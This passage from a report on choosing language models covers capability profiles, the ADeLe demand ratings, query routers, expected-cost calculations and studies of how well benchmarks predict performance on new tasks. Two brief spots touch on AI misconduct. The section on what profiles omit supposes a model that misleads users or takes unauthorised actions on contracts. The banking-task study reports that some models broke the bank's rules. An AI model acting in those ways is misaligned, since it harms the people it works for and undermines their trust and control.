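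For prediction, we can check how much the extra scales add. Zhou and colleagues trained assessors on fewer ratings, and also on GPT-4o's answer to a single question about how difficult the item was from 1 to 5:

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18, plus unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
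| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full set has a large advantage over a single difficulty rating on familiar tasks, but the advantage is less than half as large on new benchmarks. For the six reasoning models, it nearly disappears on new benchmarks, where the average AUROC is about 0.70 for the full set and 0.69 for the single rating. A buyer who only wants to predict which items a reasoning model will fail may do almost as well by asking a language model how hard each item is.

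The detailed ratings are more useful for explaining why a model fails. Zhou and colleagues also warn against keeping only the six most useful ratings, because these differ between model families. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for predicting the Llama models' results, but it wasn't in the top ten for the DeepSeek models.

They attribute the weaker results on new benchmarks mostly to the battery. It has only 20 benchmarks, so many combinations of demands are rare or missing, and the assessor has few examples to learn from before it meets them in a new task. They expect that a more varied battery would make predictions as good on new benchmarks as on familiar ones. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

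### What the battery leaves out

Some of the 18 abilities were measured with very little data. Few usable items test understanding of other minds, and only 13 of those are at level 5. The success rate at that level has a 95% interval about 17 points wide, compared with 2 to 4 points for most other abilities. The finding that reasoning training improves social understanding is therefore tentative, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

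The battery contains only text questions with answers that are easy to mark. It doesn't test whether a model can write a good report, read a chart or complete a job with tools, so it misses much of what current benchmarks measure. The ADeLe Team say the approach can be extended to images and robots. Rating the demands may be harder for agents, because what a long job requires can depend on what the agent does along the way.

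The battery also has too few very hard items. The strongest model in the study, o1, got 84% of the battery right, and models have improved a lot since its release in December 2024. If a model gets nearly everything right, its curve doesn't clearly fall at any point, so its ability levels would be mostly guesswork. Two such models could have almost identical profiles but differ greatly on harder work.

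Zhou and colleagues propose to fix this by adding harder items and a second rubric that divides the top level into levels from 5 to 10+, leaving existing ratings below 5 unchanged. Older models would fail most of the new items, so their ability levels should barely change. Until someone builds this version, ADeLe is better suited to small and cheap models than to frontier models.

### A language model as the rater

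GPT-4o was the rater and also one of the 15 models tested, and it was the most predictable of them. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3 to test whether this was because GPT-4o rates items as easy when it knows the answers. GPT-4o was still the most predictable model, and the average AUROCs hardly changed, at 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74. They also found almost no relation between the items GPT-4o rated differently from people and the items it got wrong.

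GPT-4o's ratings also changed little when the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions. The new ratings had an agreement of 0.92 with the old ones. With ratings from Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, the AUROC fell to 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks.

These checks make it unlikely that the results depend on one rater's quirks, but they can't rule out errors that language models share, such as a tendency to overrate technical wording. There are no known correct ratings to compare the models' ratings with, and Zhou and colleagues don't treat the human ratings as correct by definition. The main evidence for the models' ratings is therefore that they help predict success.

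Someone applying the scales to a new task should use the same rater and the same prompt as for the battery. Otherwise a difference between raters could look like a difference in difficulty. Rating some items by hand is also worthwhile. The researchers needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so rating them on all 18 would take 9 to 18 hours. Checking only the three or four scales with the highest ratings would catch most serious mistakes.

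### Narrower and broader scales

Other projects have chosen scales that are much narrower or much broader than ADeLe's. A fine-grained ability method from 2026 concentrates on mathematics. Its developers tested it on 41 models, and its predictions had a mean AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark. This is best compared with ADeLe's 0.84 on familiar tasks, since predicting results on an unfamiliar benchmark is harder. Even so, the two figures come from different models and items, so they don't show which method is better. Finer scales are useful for choosing a model for one subject, because they can show whether it is weak in geometry or in algebra, but they don't help predict whether a model that is good at mathematics can also read a contract.

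The OECD's AI capability indicators also place AI on scales of ability, but experts assign the levels. Experts can consider evidence that doesn't fit into a test with an answer key, such as how systems behave in practice. But a level based on judgement has no success rate attached, so it can't be used to predict how likely a particular model is to answer a particular question correctly. The indicators are more useful to a government that wants a broad picture of what AI can do than to a buyer choosing between three similar models.

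## Choosing a model with its profile

A profile helps a buyer estimate how often each model will succeed at a job. The choice also depends on what each model costs, how fast it is and how much harm its mistakes do. Most buyers choose one model for a whole task, but a program called a router can send different queries to different models.

### Choosing one model for a whole task

The decision takes five steps:

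1. List what the task demands, using demand ratings or the benchmarks most like the job. Include fixed requirements, such as a language or a maximum waiting time.
2. Rule out models that miss a fixed requirement or fall well short on an ability the task needs.
3. Use the profiles to estimate each remaining model's chance of success.
4. Calculate the expected cost per item, meaning the average over many items:

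   expected cost = price + cost of waiting + chance of failure × cost of a failure

5. Compare the best model with not using a model at all, and choose the cheaper option.

For example, the buyer who needs to find termination clauses in supplier contracts wants at least 90% of the answers to be right. Three models, invented for this example, are left after step 2. They can run overnight, so the buyer doesn't need fast answers. A paralegal could do the same work for $4 a contract.

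| Option | Chance of success | Price per contract | Expected cost if an error costs $5 | Expected cost if an error costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | $0.02 | $1.02 | $10.02 |
| Model Q | 92% | $0.10 | $0.50 | $4.10 |
| Model R | 96% | $0.60 | $0.80 | $2.60 |
| Paralegal, no model | 99% | $4.00 | $4.05 | $4.50 |

If an error costs $5, perhaps because someone soon notices it and looks up the clause, the buyer should choose model Q. It is the cheapest model that reaches 90%, and it also has the lowest expected cost. Model R would avoid four more errors per 100 contracts, saving $20, but would cost $50 more to run.

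If an error costs $50, perhaps because the company misses a deadline to cancel, those four errors cost $200 and model R is the better choice. The two models break even at $12.50 per error. A buyer who looked only at the 90% minimum would choose model Q in both cases, so the minimum has to rise with the cost of an error.

The estimates also need to be more accurate when errors are expensive. At $5 per error, model Q remains the better choice unless its true success rate is below 86%. At $50, model R is better only if model Q's true rate is below 95%, which is 3 points above its estimated rate. BenchPress's predictions of benchmark scores are typically off by more than 3 points, so the buyer would have to test both models on real contracts.

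Sometimes the best choice is not to use a model. Suppose some of the contracts are poor scans, and model R's predicted success rate on them is only 85%. If each error costs $50, model R's expected cost is $8.10 per contract, compared with $4.50 for the paralegal. The buyer should give the paralegal any group of contracts on which model R's chance of success is below about 92%. If each error cost $500, the paralegal would be the cheapest option for all the contracts.

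*Trust by Design* proposes a different rule for BELLA, a system for recommending models. The rule drops every model that falls below a set level on any skill the task needs, then picks the one with the highest expected performance within the budget. With a budget of $1 per contract, this rule would favour model R even when an error costs only $5, because it doesn't consider whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra money.

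### Price and speed

The price in the formula is the price of completing an item, which can differ a lot from the advertised price per token. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 leading models from 2025 on a shared set of ten benchmarks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same prices per token, but GPT-5 cost $416 to run and Gemini cost $769 because it used more tokens.

Models with similar scores and costs can also differ in speed. On τ²-bench, Li and colleagues estimate a response time of 262 seconds for a Qwen3 reasoning model and 32 seconds for GLM-4.6. This difference matters little for work that runs overnight. But if an employee who costs $40 an hour waits 18 seconds for model Q or 90 seconds for model R, the waiting adds $0.20 to the cost of model Q and $1.00 to that of model R. Model R is then worthwhile only when an error costs more than $32.50.

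### Routers that use scores and named skills

A router makes a similar comparison for every query. It estimates how well each model would answer, may subtract a penalty for price, and sends the query to the model with the highest score. Routers differ mainly in the kind of profile they use for the estimate.

Model-SAT, a router that Zhang, Zhan and Ye described in *Capability Instruction Tuning* (2025), uses test scores to choose a model. It tests each model on 50 small tasks from MMLU, with 20 questions per task, and records the results as text, such as 75% on psychology and 55% on mathematics. A small language model takes this text and the user's query and estimates the chance that the tested model can handle the query. It was trained on queries that various models had answered well or badly.

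The router Model-SAT was tested with five models of under 10 billion parameters. On five datasets that were not in its training data, it averaged 73.0%, compared with 69.0% for the best single model. Using the best model for each dataset would have averaged 72.4%, so a buyer who knew which model suited each kind of task could have had most of the gain without a router.

*InferenceDynamics* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that scores models by ability and by field of knowledge. A model's score in a field such as law comes from its results on earlier questions that needed law. For each new query, GPT-4o-mini lists the abilities and fields needed, in order of importance. Each field on the list counts half as much as the one before, so if a query needs law first and medicine second, law counts for two-thirds and medicine for one-third. A model that scores 80 on law and 65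 on medicine gets 75, and a model that scores 70 and 90 gets 77. The router does the same for abilities, adds the two results and picks the model with the highest total.

With eight models and four unseen benchmarks, InferenceDynamics averaged 74.6%, compared with 73.3% for the best single model. Using the best model for each benchmark would also have averaged 74.6%. The router seemed to match queries to models' strengths, sending 91% of one benchmark's coding queries to Qwen2.5-Max, the best of the eight at coding. With a penalty for price, it nearly matched the best single model on two of the benchmarks at about half the cost.

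BELLA would identify the skills from the models' answers. In one example, a share price rises from $50 to $80, and the task is to find the percentage change. The model answers $30. A second model, the critic, marks the choice of figures and the subtraction as correct, but the interpretation of the question as wrong. BELLA would group similar comments into skills, then record how often each model shows each skill when a task needs it. This could give a buyer a clear reason for a recommendation, but *Trust by Design* presents only the design, without results.

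### Routers that use vectors

*EmbedLLM* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents each model as a vector, a list of numbers with no labels. Its dataset contains 112 open models' answers to about 36,000 questions from ten benchmarks. Each question also has a vector, based on its text. Training adjusts the model vectors so that a model's vector and a question's vector together predict, as accurately as possible, whether the model got the question right.

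On new questions from the same benchmarks, these predictions were right 74.1% of the time. The router did better than the best single model over the whole test, but on each benchmark it only came close to that benchmark's best model. Zhuang and colleagues also left out one benchmark at a time and used the vectors to predict how the models would rank on it. The predicted and actual rankings had a statistically significant relationship on seven of the ten benchmarks.

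Adding a model to EmbedLLM requires more training. *LOCUS* (Patel, Cocke and Joshi, 2026) avoids retraining by using a network that turns any list of a model's scored answers into a vector. About 128 scored answers per model were enough to make useful vectors for 16 models left out of the network's training. LOCUS also needed up to 4.8 times fewer scored questions per model than earlier methods to reach the same routing accuracy.

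With 1,024 scored questions per model, the LOCUS router picked a model that answered correctly 64.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for EmbedLLM. But they were about equally accurate at predicting whether individual answers would be correct, at 70.0% and 69.5%. A router has to pick one model that will answer correctly, so ranking the top few models slightly better can matter more than average prediction accuracy across all 112.

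Patel and colleagues also used the vectors to choose 15 varied models, and routing among those 15 was as accurate as routing among all 112. The vectors can help identify a replacement when a model is unavailable. On average, a model and its nearest neighbour were both right or both wrong on up to 79% of questions.

### Routers that use public information

A newly released model may have no scored answers that a router can use. *RouteProfile* (Xu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) builds a profile for such a model from public information, including the model card (the developer's published description). It arranges this information as a graph that links each model to its family and its benchmarks, and each benchmark to a domain such as mathematics. Information passes along the links, so a model's profile also reflects other models in its family and the benchmarks it was tested on.

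One test of the profiles used 600 questions and eight models, with a router that had no record of how any of the models answered queries. Putting the public information into plain text gave 53.2% accuracy, below the 54.7% of the best single model. The best graph profile without training gave 58.0%, and the best trained one gave 61.3%. The last two figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of several versions tested on the same questions. The weakest trained version got only 55.5%.

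Including model family helped more consistently than including benchmark domain. Adding the family to a model's benchmark scores improved all three types of graph profile, by 1.7 to 5.1 points. Adding the domain as well improved the trained profile by 8.1 points and one untrained profile by 1.4, but made the other untrained profile 1.7 points worse. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

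Xu and colleagues also added a new model, Mistral Small, to two routers already trained on seven others. With a plain-text profile, neither router sent it any query that it answered correctly. With the best graph profile, one router sent it many more queries, and those it answered correctly made up 41% of all queries. Passing information two steps along the graph instead of three reduced that share to 8%, so a buyer can't yet rely on this method to route queries well to a new model.

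The tests of these systems differ in how closely they match a buyer's situation:

| System | What it needs from a new model | Tests on unseen tasks | Tests with added models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-SAT | Answers to 1,000 questions | Routing on five datasets | Described, but without accuracy figures |
| InferenceDynamics | Answers to questions from 20 datasets | Routing on four benchmarks | Seven models, added one at a time |
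| BELLA | Answers, with a critic's comments | Proposed only | None |
| EmbedLLM | Scored answers and more training | Predicting model rankings, but not routing | None in the main tests |
| LOCUS | About 128 scored answers | New questions from familiar benchmarks only | 16 models |
| RouteProfile | Public information | Routing without any earlier answers | One model |

InferenceDynamics has the best evidence for a buyer who has a new task and whose list of models keeps changing. As Shi and colleagues added models, it continued to score higher than every individual model, or all but one.

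### Do routers beat simple rules?

A router should do better than always using the best model, or it isn't worth the trouble. Li and colleagues compared ten routing methods under the same conditions. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the averages for their test of 20 small models on 15 datasets, including these:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random model for each query | 48.8% |
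| RouterDC, a trained router | 61.3% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
| Model-SAT | 71.9% |
| Avengers | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% |
| A correct model whenever there is one | 91.6% |

The better routers beat the best single model by 3 to 4 points, but RouterDC did worse than that model. Avengers did as well as any trained router, although it only sorts questions into 64 groups by similarity and uses the models that did best on each group. No router did better than using the best model for each dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the gain comes from recognising broad types of question, such as mathematics or code.

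Li and colleagues take the last row of the table as evidence that routing is far from its limit. On questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, Avengers chose one of those models only 24.6% of the time. But some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, and no router could predict which. The achievable limit is therefore below 91.6%, though it isn't clear how far below.

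In the test of 13 leading models, GPT-5 was the best single one. The top routers raised average accuracy by up to 4% relative to GPT-5, or matched its accuracy while cutting the cost by up to 31.7%. Several other routers never matched its accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial router that chose from its own larger list of models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was on that list. That result dates from around the start of 2026, and the service may have changed since.

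Another simple rule is to always use a cheaper model. Li and colleagues' results for single models show how this would do, though they don't test it as a routing method. Across the ten benchmarks, Qwen3-235B averaged 55.1% for $22, while GPT-5 averaged 65.6% for $416. Whether the cheaper model is adequate depends on the task. On the mathematics benchmark LiveMathBench, Qwen3-235B scored 76% for $0.23, while GPT-5 scored 79% for $4.09. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-235B scored 9% and GPT-5 scored 26%.

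Nearest-neighbour lookup is a simple way to choose a model for each question. It finds the most similar earlier questions and uses the model that did best on them. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares it with 11 trained routers on five benchmarks, measuring how well each method ranks the models for a given question. On a scale where 1 is perfect, lookup scored between 0.665 and 0.887, and no trained router beat it by more than 0.006. *LLM Router* (2026) tried several more complex designs and found no improvement distinguishable from noise.

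Developers of new routers report larger advantages over lookup. Zhuang and colleagues found that lookup predicted individual answers correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.1% for EmbedLLM. On the four unseen benchmarks used to test InferenceDynamics, lookup averaged 72.3%, below the best single model. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) points out that lookup depends on similar questions suiting similar models. Lookup also needs earlier questions that resemble the new ones, so a profile may be more useful when the task is unfamiliar. The evidence for that is still thin because it comes mostly from developers testing their own routers.

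Most buyers should start by sorting their queries into types, such as contracts, emails and code, and using the cheapest adequate model for each type. This needs no router if the queries already arrive through separate forms or applications. A router is worth adding when queries of different types arrive mixed together, or when easy and hard queries look alike to the person sorting them. The buyer should check that the router beats the simple rule on queries it hasn't seen, with its own running cost included. InferenceDynamics, for instance, calls another language model for every query.

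### What a capability profile omits

A capability profile shows how often a model succeeds at a task, but not whether the model is honest about its work or does only what it has permission to do. Some benchmarks come close to measuring honesty. ADeLe, for example, has a scale for knowing what one does and doesn't know. But a model could recognise that it is unsure and still present a guess as fact.

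A model can score highly on mathematics or coding benchmarks and still mislead its users or go beyond its authorised tasks. Detecting such behaviour requires separate alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Such behaviour is hard to include in the expected cost because it may be rare and very expensive. Suppose model R has permission to edit and send contracts, and on one contract in 10,000 it does something unauthorised that costs $100,000. That adds $10 to the expected cost of every contract, nearly four times the $2.60 in the example. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the buyer would need about 30,000 realistic trials without an incident.

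It is more practical to treat honesty and staying within authorised tasks as requirements in step 2. The buyer can read the developer's safety report and any independent tests, and reject a model with serious known problems however good its profile is. Limiting the model's permissions also helps. A model that only has to find termination clauses needs permission to read the contracts, but not to edit them or send email.

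## How well profiles predict performance on new tasks

A profile can predict scores accurately without helping anyone choose a model. Suppose two models would score 70% and 72% on a job. Predictions of 71% and 70% are off by only 1 and 2 points, but they rank the worse model first. Much less accurate predictions, such as 50% and 60%, would put the models in the right order. A buyer can already use the overall ranking for free, so a profile is only useful for choosing if it leads to a better model than the ranking does. Most studies measure how accurately a profile predicts scores, and far fewer check whether it improves the choice.

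### Four levels of novelty

The results also depend on how new the target is:

| What is new | What the predictor can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Other models' scores on the same benchmark | A new model's score on GPQA Diamond |
| The question | The model's answers to similar questions | More problems from a mathematics benchmark |
| The task | The model's results on other tasks | Contract review, for a model tested on exam questions |
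| The kind of work | Mostly results on short questions | Settling a bank customer's request, with tools and rules |

Good predictions for a new model or a new question don't establish that predictions for a new task will be good. When only the model is new, other models' scores show how hard the benchmark is, and when only the question is new, the model's own record on the task gives a good idea of its success rate. A buyer with a new task has no scores on it from any model.

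Performance on tasks with many steps is also harder to predict, because small differences in accuracy accumulate. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task about 67% of the time. A similar model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it only about 36% of the time. On a benchmark of single questions, the two models would be 3 points apart, which is easily within the sampling error of a short test.

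### A known benchmark and a new model

An early large test used results from BIG-bench. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 results from 51 models in six families, on 313 subtasks. Each record gave the model's family and size, the subtask, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the score. They trained a small neural network to predict the score from the other details, then made the test harder in stages:

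| Results hidden from the predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| A random tenth of all results | 95% |
| Every result for a particular model on a particular subtask | 93% |
| Every result for a whole family on a particular subtask | 89% |
| Two families' results on a third of the subtasks | 86% |
| Every result for the largest PaLM model | 15% |

When the network predicted a model's score on a subtask with two worked examples, it could often use the same model's scores on that subtask with one and three examples, which makes the 95% less impressive. Even in the 86% test, it had the two families' scores on other subtasks and other families' scores on the hidden subtasks. No subtask was new to every model, so all these tests belong to the easiest level of novelty.

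The last row is closest to the case of a new frontier model. The network had results for two smaller PaLM models but none for the largest, and its typical error was 27 points. When Ye and colleagues added a tenth of the largest model's results to the training data, the variance explained rose from 15% to 68%. The largest GPT-3 model was easier to predict, with 70% of the variance explained without any of its own results. Methods that shorten benchmarks have the same weakness when they learn from weaker models, and here too a few measurements on the new model helped a lot.

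BenchPress starts from such measurements and has a median error of 4.6 points on much newer models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted each score from the benchmark's average and the model's overall strength, with a median error of about 8 points. A model's particular strengths and weaknesses therefore help to predict its scores.

The typical error can be much larger on benchmarks that resemble work. In a separate analysis, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted each benchmark from the one most strongly correlated with it. The median error was 0.3 points for the mathematics contest BRUMO 2025 but 11.4 points for ComplexFuncBench, which tests sequences of tool calls, even though its predictor was a benchmark of simulated airline customer service.

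Two benchmarks made from paid work, SWE-Lancer and GDPval, are harder to judge. SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, has one of the five highest weights on BenchPress's general component. This suggests that generally strong models do well on it, but all the benchmarks have fairly similar weights, and these were calculated from a table in which more than three-quarters of the entries are predictions. GDPval's near-perfect correlation with a web-research benchmark is based on only five models. Someone choosing a model for such work shouldn't assume the prediction error will be 4.6 points.

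### A forecast that can now be checked

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted the scores of models that didn't exist yet. They fitted a straight line to the Chatbot Arena ratings of the leading models over time and extended it to estimate the best rating at a future date. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert this rating into a benchmark score.

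The researchers made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. They predicted that general-purpose models would reach 54% or 55% with simple agent software (the paper gives both figures), and 85% to 87% with the best available software. The forecasts are far apart because agent software greatly affected scores at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple software and 62% with the best public alternative.

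In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the higher forecast was only a few points too high. The same model solved about 74% with mini-SWE-agent, which is about as simple as the software in the lower forecast, so that forecast was almost 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they might underestimate progress because their method left out the gains from letting models reason for longer, and that omission probably explains much of the error.

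Their earlier checks had suggested a typical error of about 10 points. But those checks used ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, and some covered only two months. The forecast covered most of a year on a benchmark of long tasks, while developers were changing how they trained models.

This kind of forecast can help a company plan when to try automating a job, but not choose between models, because any two models with the same Chatbot Arena rating get the same predicted score.

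### A new question in a known task

Ordinary item response theory can't predict the answer to a new question, because it needs earlier models' answers to estimate the question's difficulty. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, use the question's text instead. Their formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + u₁ × q₁ + u₂ × q₂ + …))),

where α is the model's general level on the task, the u's are its particular strengths, and the q's describe what the question requires. A neural network calculates the q's from the text.

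Suppose α is 0.5 and the u's are 1.0 and −0.5. For a question with q's of 0.8 and 0.6, the sum in the inner brackets is 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.0, and the chance of success is 73%. For a question with q's of −0.5 and 1.0, the sum is −0.5 and the chance is 38%. The same model can therefore have very different predicted chances of success on two questions, even if nobody has tried either before.

Shang and colleagues tested the method on 11 sets of questions from HELM, with 436 to 29,407 questions each. For each set, they hid a fifth of the questions, fitted the formula to the rest, and repeated this until every question had been hidden once. They then calculated AUROC for each model, to check how well the method predicted which questions that model would get right, and for each question, to check how well it predicted which models would answer correctly.

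The method did well on both measures when the hidden questions came from the same set. It also consistently ranked models better than a simpler version that gave each model one ability and each question one difficulty. But a separate regression for each model, using the same text with no shared list of abilities, sometimes did even better. The results are therefore good evidence that the text of a question helps, but weaker evidence that a short list of abilities is the best way to use it.

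Shang and colleagues summarise each set of AUROCs by its 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of the questions or models exceed. The results therefore reflect the method's better cases, and could be high even if its predictions for most questions or models were mediocre.

### A new task

Shang and colleagues also fitted the formula to one set of questions and tested it on another. The AUROC for predicting which questions a model would get right usually fell much closer to 0.5, even with this favourable summary. Factual questions, for example, may be hard for very different reasons than mathematics questions.

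Ranking the models on a new set worked better, although the results varied widely between pairs of sets. Ranking probably worked better because strong models tend to be strong on both sets, so the general level α still gives a reasonable order when the q's don't help. The detailed profile may therefore add little to the ranking. Shang and colleagues conclude that such predictions shouldn't replace direct testing on representative data. ADeLe's demand ratings carry over better, but they also predict less well on new benchmarks.

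A task can also be new because nobody knows the answers yet. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money, and all had launched after the models' training data ended. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised.

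The researchers then checked which benchmarks went with success at forecasting, using 19 of the models:

| Benchmark | Variance explained in forecasting success | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 2% to 66% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9% | 0% to 44% |
| MMLU-Pro | 4% | 0% to 36% |

(The intervals are added here, using the standard formula for a correlation.) Only the result for Humanity's Last Exam was statistically significant. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that forecasting depends more on connecting ideas across fields than on recalling facts, the skill they think MMLU-Pro measures.

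That may be right, but 19 models are too few to show it. The intervals overlap so much that MMLU-Pro could be as good a guide as Humanity's Last Exam. Several of the models also come from the same families, so the sample provides less evidence than 19 unrelated models would.

The forecasting results were noisy too. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the exercise with 26 other projects, the two rankings of the models correlated at only about 0.54. If both rounds were equally noisy, even a perfect measure of forecasting ability would explain only about 54% of the variance in one round. A benchmark may therefore correlate weakly with a real outcome because the outcome depends heavily on luck or because the benchmark is a poor guide.

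The best model also depends on what counts as success. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model ranked the 30 projects more accurately than its reasoning model did, but the reasoning model would have been the better choice for an investor who could back only five. Its top five projects raised 89% as much money as the true top five, compared with 83% for the chat model's.

### Work done over many steps

*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark profiles with behaviour on longer jobs. The study tested 15 commercially available models from eight families on the banking tasks in τ²-bench. In these tasks, a model deals with a simulated customer, uses the bank's tools and must follow the bank's rules, such as those on identity checks.

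Each model's profile had seven scores, mostly from familiar benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and IFBench. They covered understanding a task, finding information, knowledge, long documents, reasoning, following precise instructions, and judging whether its own answers were right. For behaviour, an automated process read the full record of each attempt, 1,451 in all, and marked it in seven categories:

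- understanding the customer's goal
- keeping track of new information
- planning
- choosing actions
- monitoring progress
- recovering from errors
- knowing when to stop

The process scored each attempt 1 for full success in a category, 0.5 for partial success and 0 for failure, and skipped any category it couldn't judge from that attempt. Guo and colleagues then left out one model family at a time, fitted a regression to the others, and used it to predict the omitted family's behaviour from its benchmark scores.

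In all seven categories, the predictions were more accurate than using the average score of the other models. They were most accurate for choosing actions and planning, and least accurate for recovering from errors and knowing when to stop. Most benchmark questions end after one answer, so a model has little chance to notice and fix a mistake. Recovery scores also come from fewer attempts, since a model has to make an error before it can recover.

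The profiles explained 37% of the variance in overall behaviour scores, with an average error of 4.5 points, compared with 5.9 for predicting the average. These were the largest differences between the predicted and actual scores, with GPT-5.5 for comparison:

| Model | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.7 | 70.7 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.3 | 68.9 | +6.6 |
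| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 72.8 | +6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.2 | 69.7 | +5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63.4 | 68.5 | +5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.0 | 66.5 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.4 | 49.9 | −4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.7 | 56.0 | −5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 54.8 | −13.7 |

All three Claude models did better than their profiles predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse, although the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash scored within a point of its prediction. MiniMax M3 scored highest on the benchmark for following precise instructions but worst on behaviour, while Claude Opus 5 scored lowest on that benchmark but best on behaviour.

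These differences seem to be more than bad luck on a few tasks. When Guo and colleagues divided the tasks into separate groups, mostly the same models did better or worse than predicted in each group. They also restarted three models a total of 195 times from identical points in earlier conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's rules most often, GLM-5.2 less often and Claude Fable 5 only occasionally. Telling the models to check the requirements before acting didn't change that order. Some of the starting points came from cases the researchers had already examined, so the exact size of the differences between the models is uncertain.

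Guo and colleagues also predicted how well each model completed the tasks. The average error was 8.5 points when they predicted the average result, 6.9 when they used the benchmark profile and 4.8 when they used the behaviour scores. Adding the benchmark profile to the behaviour scores only reduced the error to 4.6. Watching a model work therefore seems more informative than its benchmark scores, but the comparison favours the behaviour scores because they come from the same attempts as the results they predict, and so partly measure the same successes and failures.

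### Evidence from real jobs

The banking tasks are a simulation in which another language model plays the customer and a program checks the result. The Kickstarter study uses real outcomes, but each prediction is a single comparison, and the models didn't have to act on it. Neither study shows how well a profile predicts performance in a real job.

A direct test would require measuring several models' profiles in advance, giving the models the same job, and checking the quality of their work. Business records rarely allow this comparison. A company that uses only one model can see how well that model does, but not how well the models it rejected would have done. Its staff may also correct the model's mistakes before anyone records them.

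Even a successful test in one company might not apply to another, because results can depend a lot on the setting. For example, Grynets and colleagues' change to a system for sorting requests helped on one deployment and hurt on another. Someone who hears that a profile predicted success at a job therefore needs to know whose job it was and how similar it is to their own.

### Does a profile beat the overall ranking?

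In the BIG-bench study, how well profiles work can depend heavily on whether they are used to predict scores or to choose a model. Ye and colleagues compared their neural network with a baseline that gives each model a general level and each subtask a difficulty. The baseline puts models in nearly the same order on every subtask, much like an overall ranking. In the test with two families and a third of the subtasks hidden, the network explained 86% of the variance in scores and the baseline explained 62%.

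But the network was hardly better than the baseline at ranking the results within a subtask. Its Kendall's tau was 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the baseline. Ignoring ties, that means it ordered about 71% of pairs correctly instead of 69%, and the difference was smaller than the typical variation between test runs. On the easy random split, the network's tau was 0.61 and the baseline's was 0.36. The network lost most of its advantage in ranking when the test became more realistic, but kept much of its advantage in predicting scores.

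BenchPress has no comparable result, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report how many pairs of models a ranking by overall strength would order correctly.

Shang and colleagues tested their method on new questions within a known task, comparing it with each model's plain average on the other questions in the set. Their method was consistently better at predicting which models would get a particular question right, at least by the 90th-percentile measure. This is useful for a router, which can choose a different model for every question. It matters less to a buyer who needs one model for the whole task, since the plain average on similar questions already directly estimates how well each model will do.

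The best evidence on new tasks comes from the routers described earlier. On unseen tasks, InferenceDynamics beat the best single model by about 1 point, and Model-SAT did so by 4 points, though it was choosing among small models. Both results come from the routers' own developers.

The banking study covers work with many steps, and its published scores can be used to compare its fitted predictions with a simple overall ranking. Ranking the 15 models by the plain average of their seven benchmark scores gives a correlation of about 0.50 with the ranking by actual behaviour. The ranking from the fitted predictions has a correlation of only about 0.17. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the largest error, the correlations are 0.67 for the plain average and 0.38 for the fitted predictions.

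Someone who chose the model with the highest predicted behaviour score would have picked Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second to last. Someone who chose the model with the highest plain average would have picked Claude Fable 5, which came second. With only 15 models, the result could easily be different in another study, and predictions for different families are harder to rank together because they come from slightly different regressions. Still, this result shows that predictions can have a lower average error than a simple guess and lead to a bad choice.

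The overall ranking isn't reliable either. In the Kickstarter study, the Claude models did worse than most of the others despite strong scores on common benchmarks, and a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters beat one with 27 billion. When a profile and the overall ranking favour different models, the evidence is too weak to trust either method by default, so the buyer should test both models on the actual task.

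## Checking the choice on your own task

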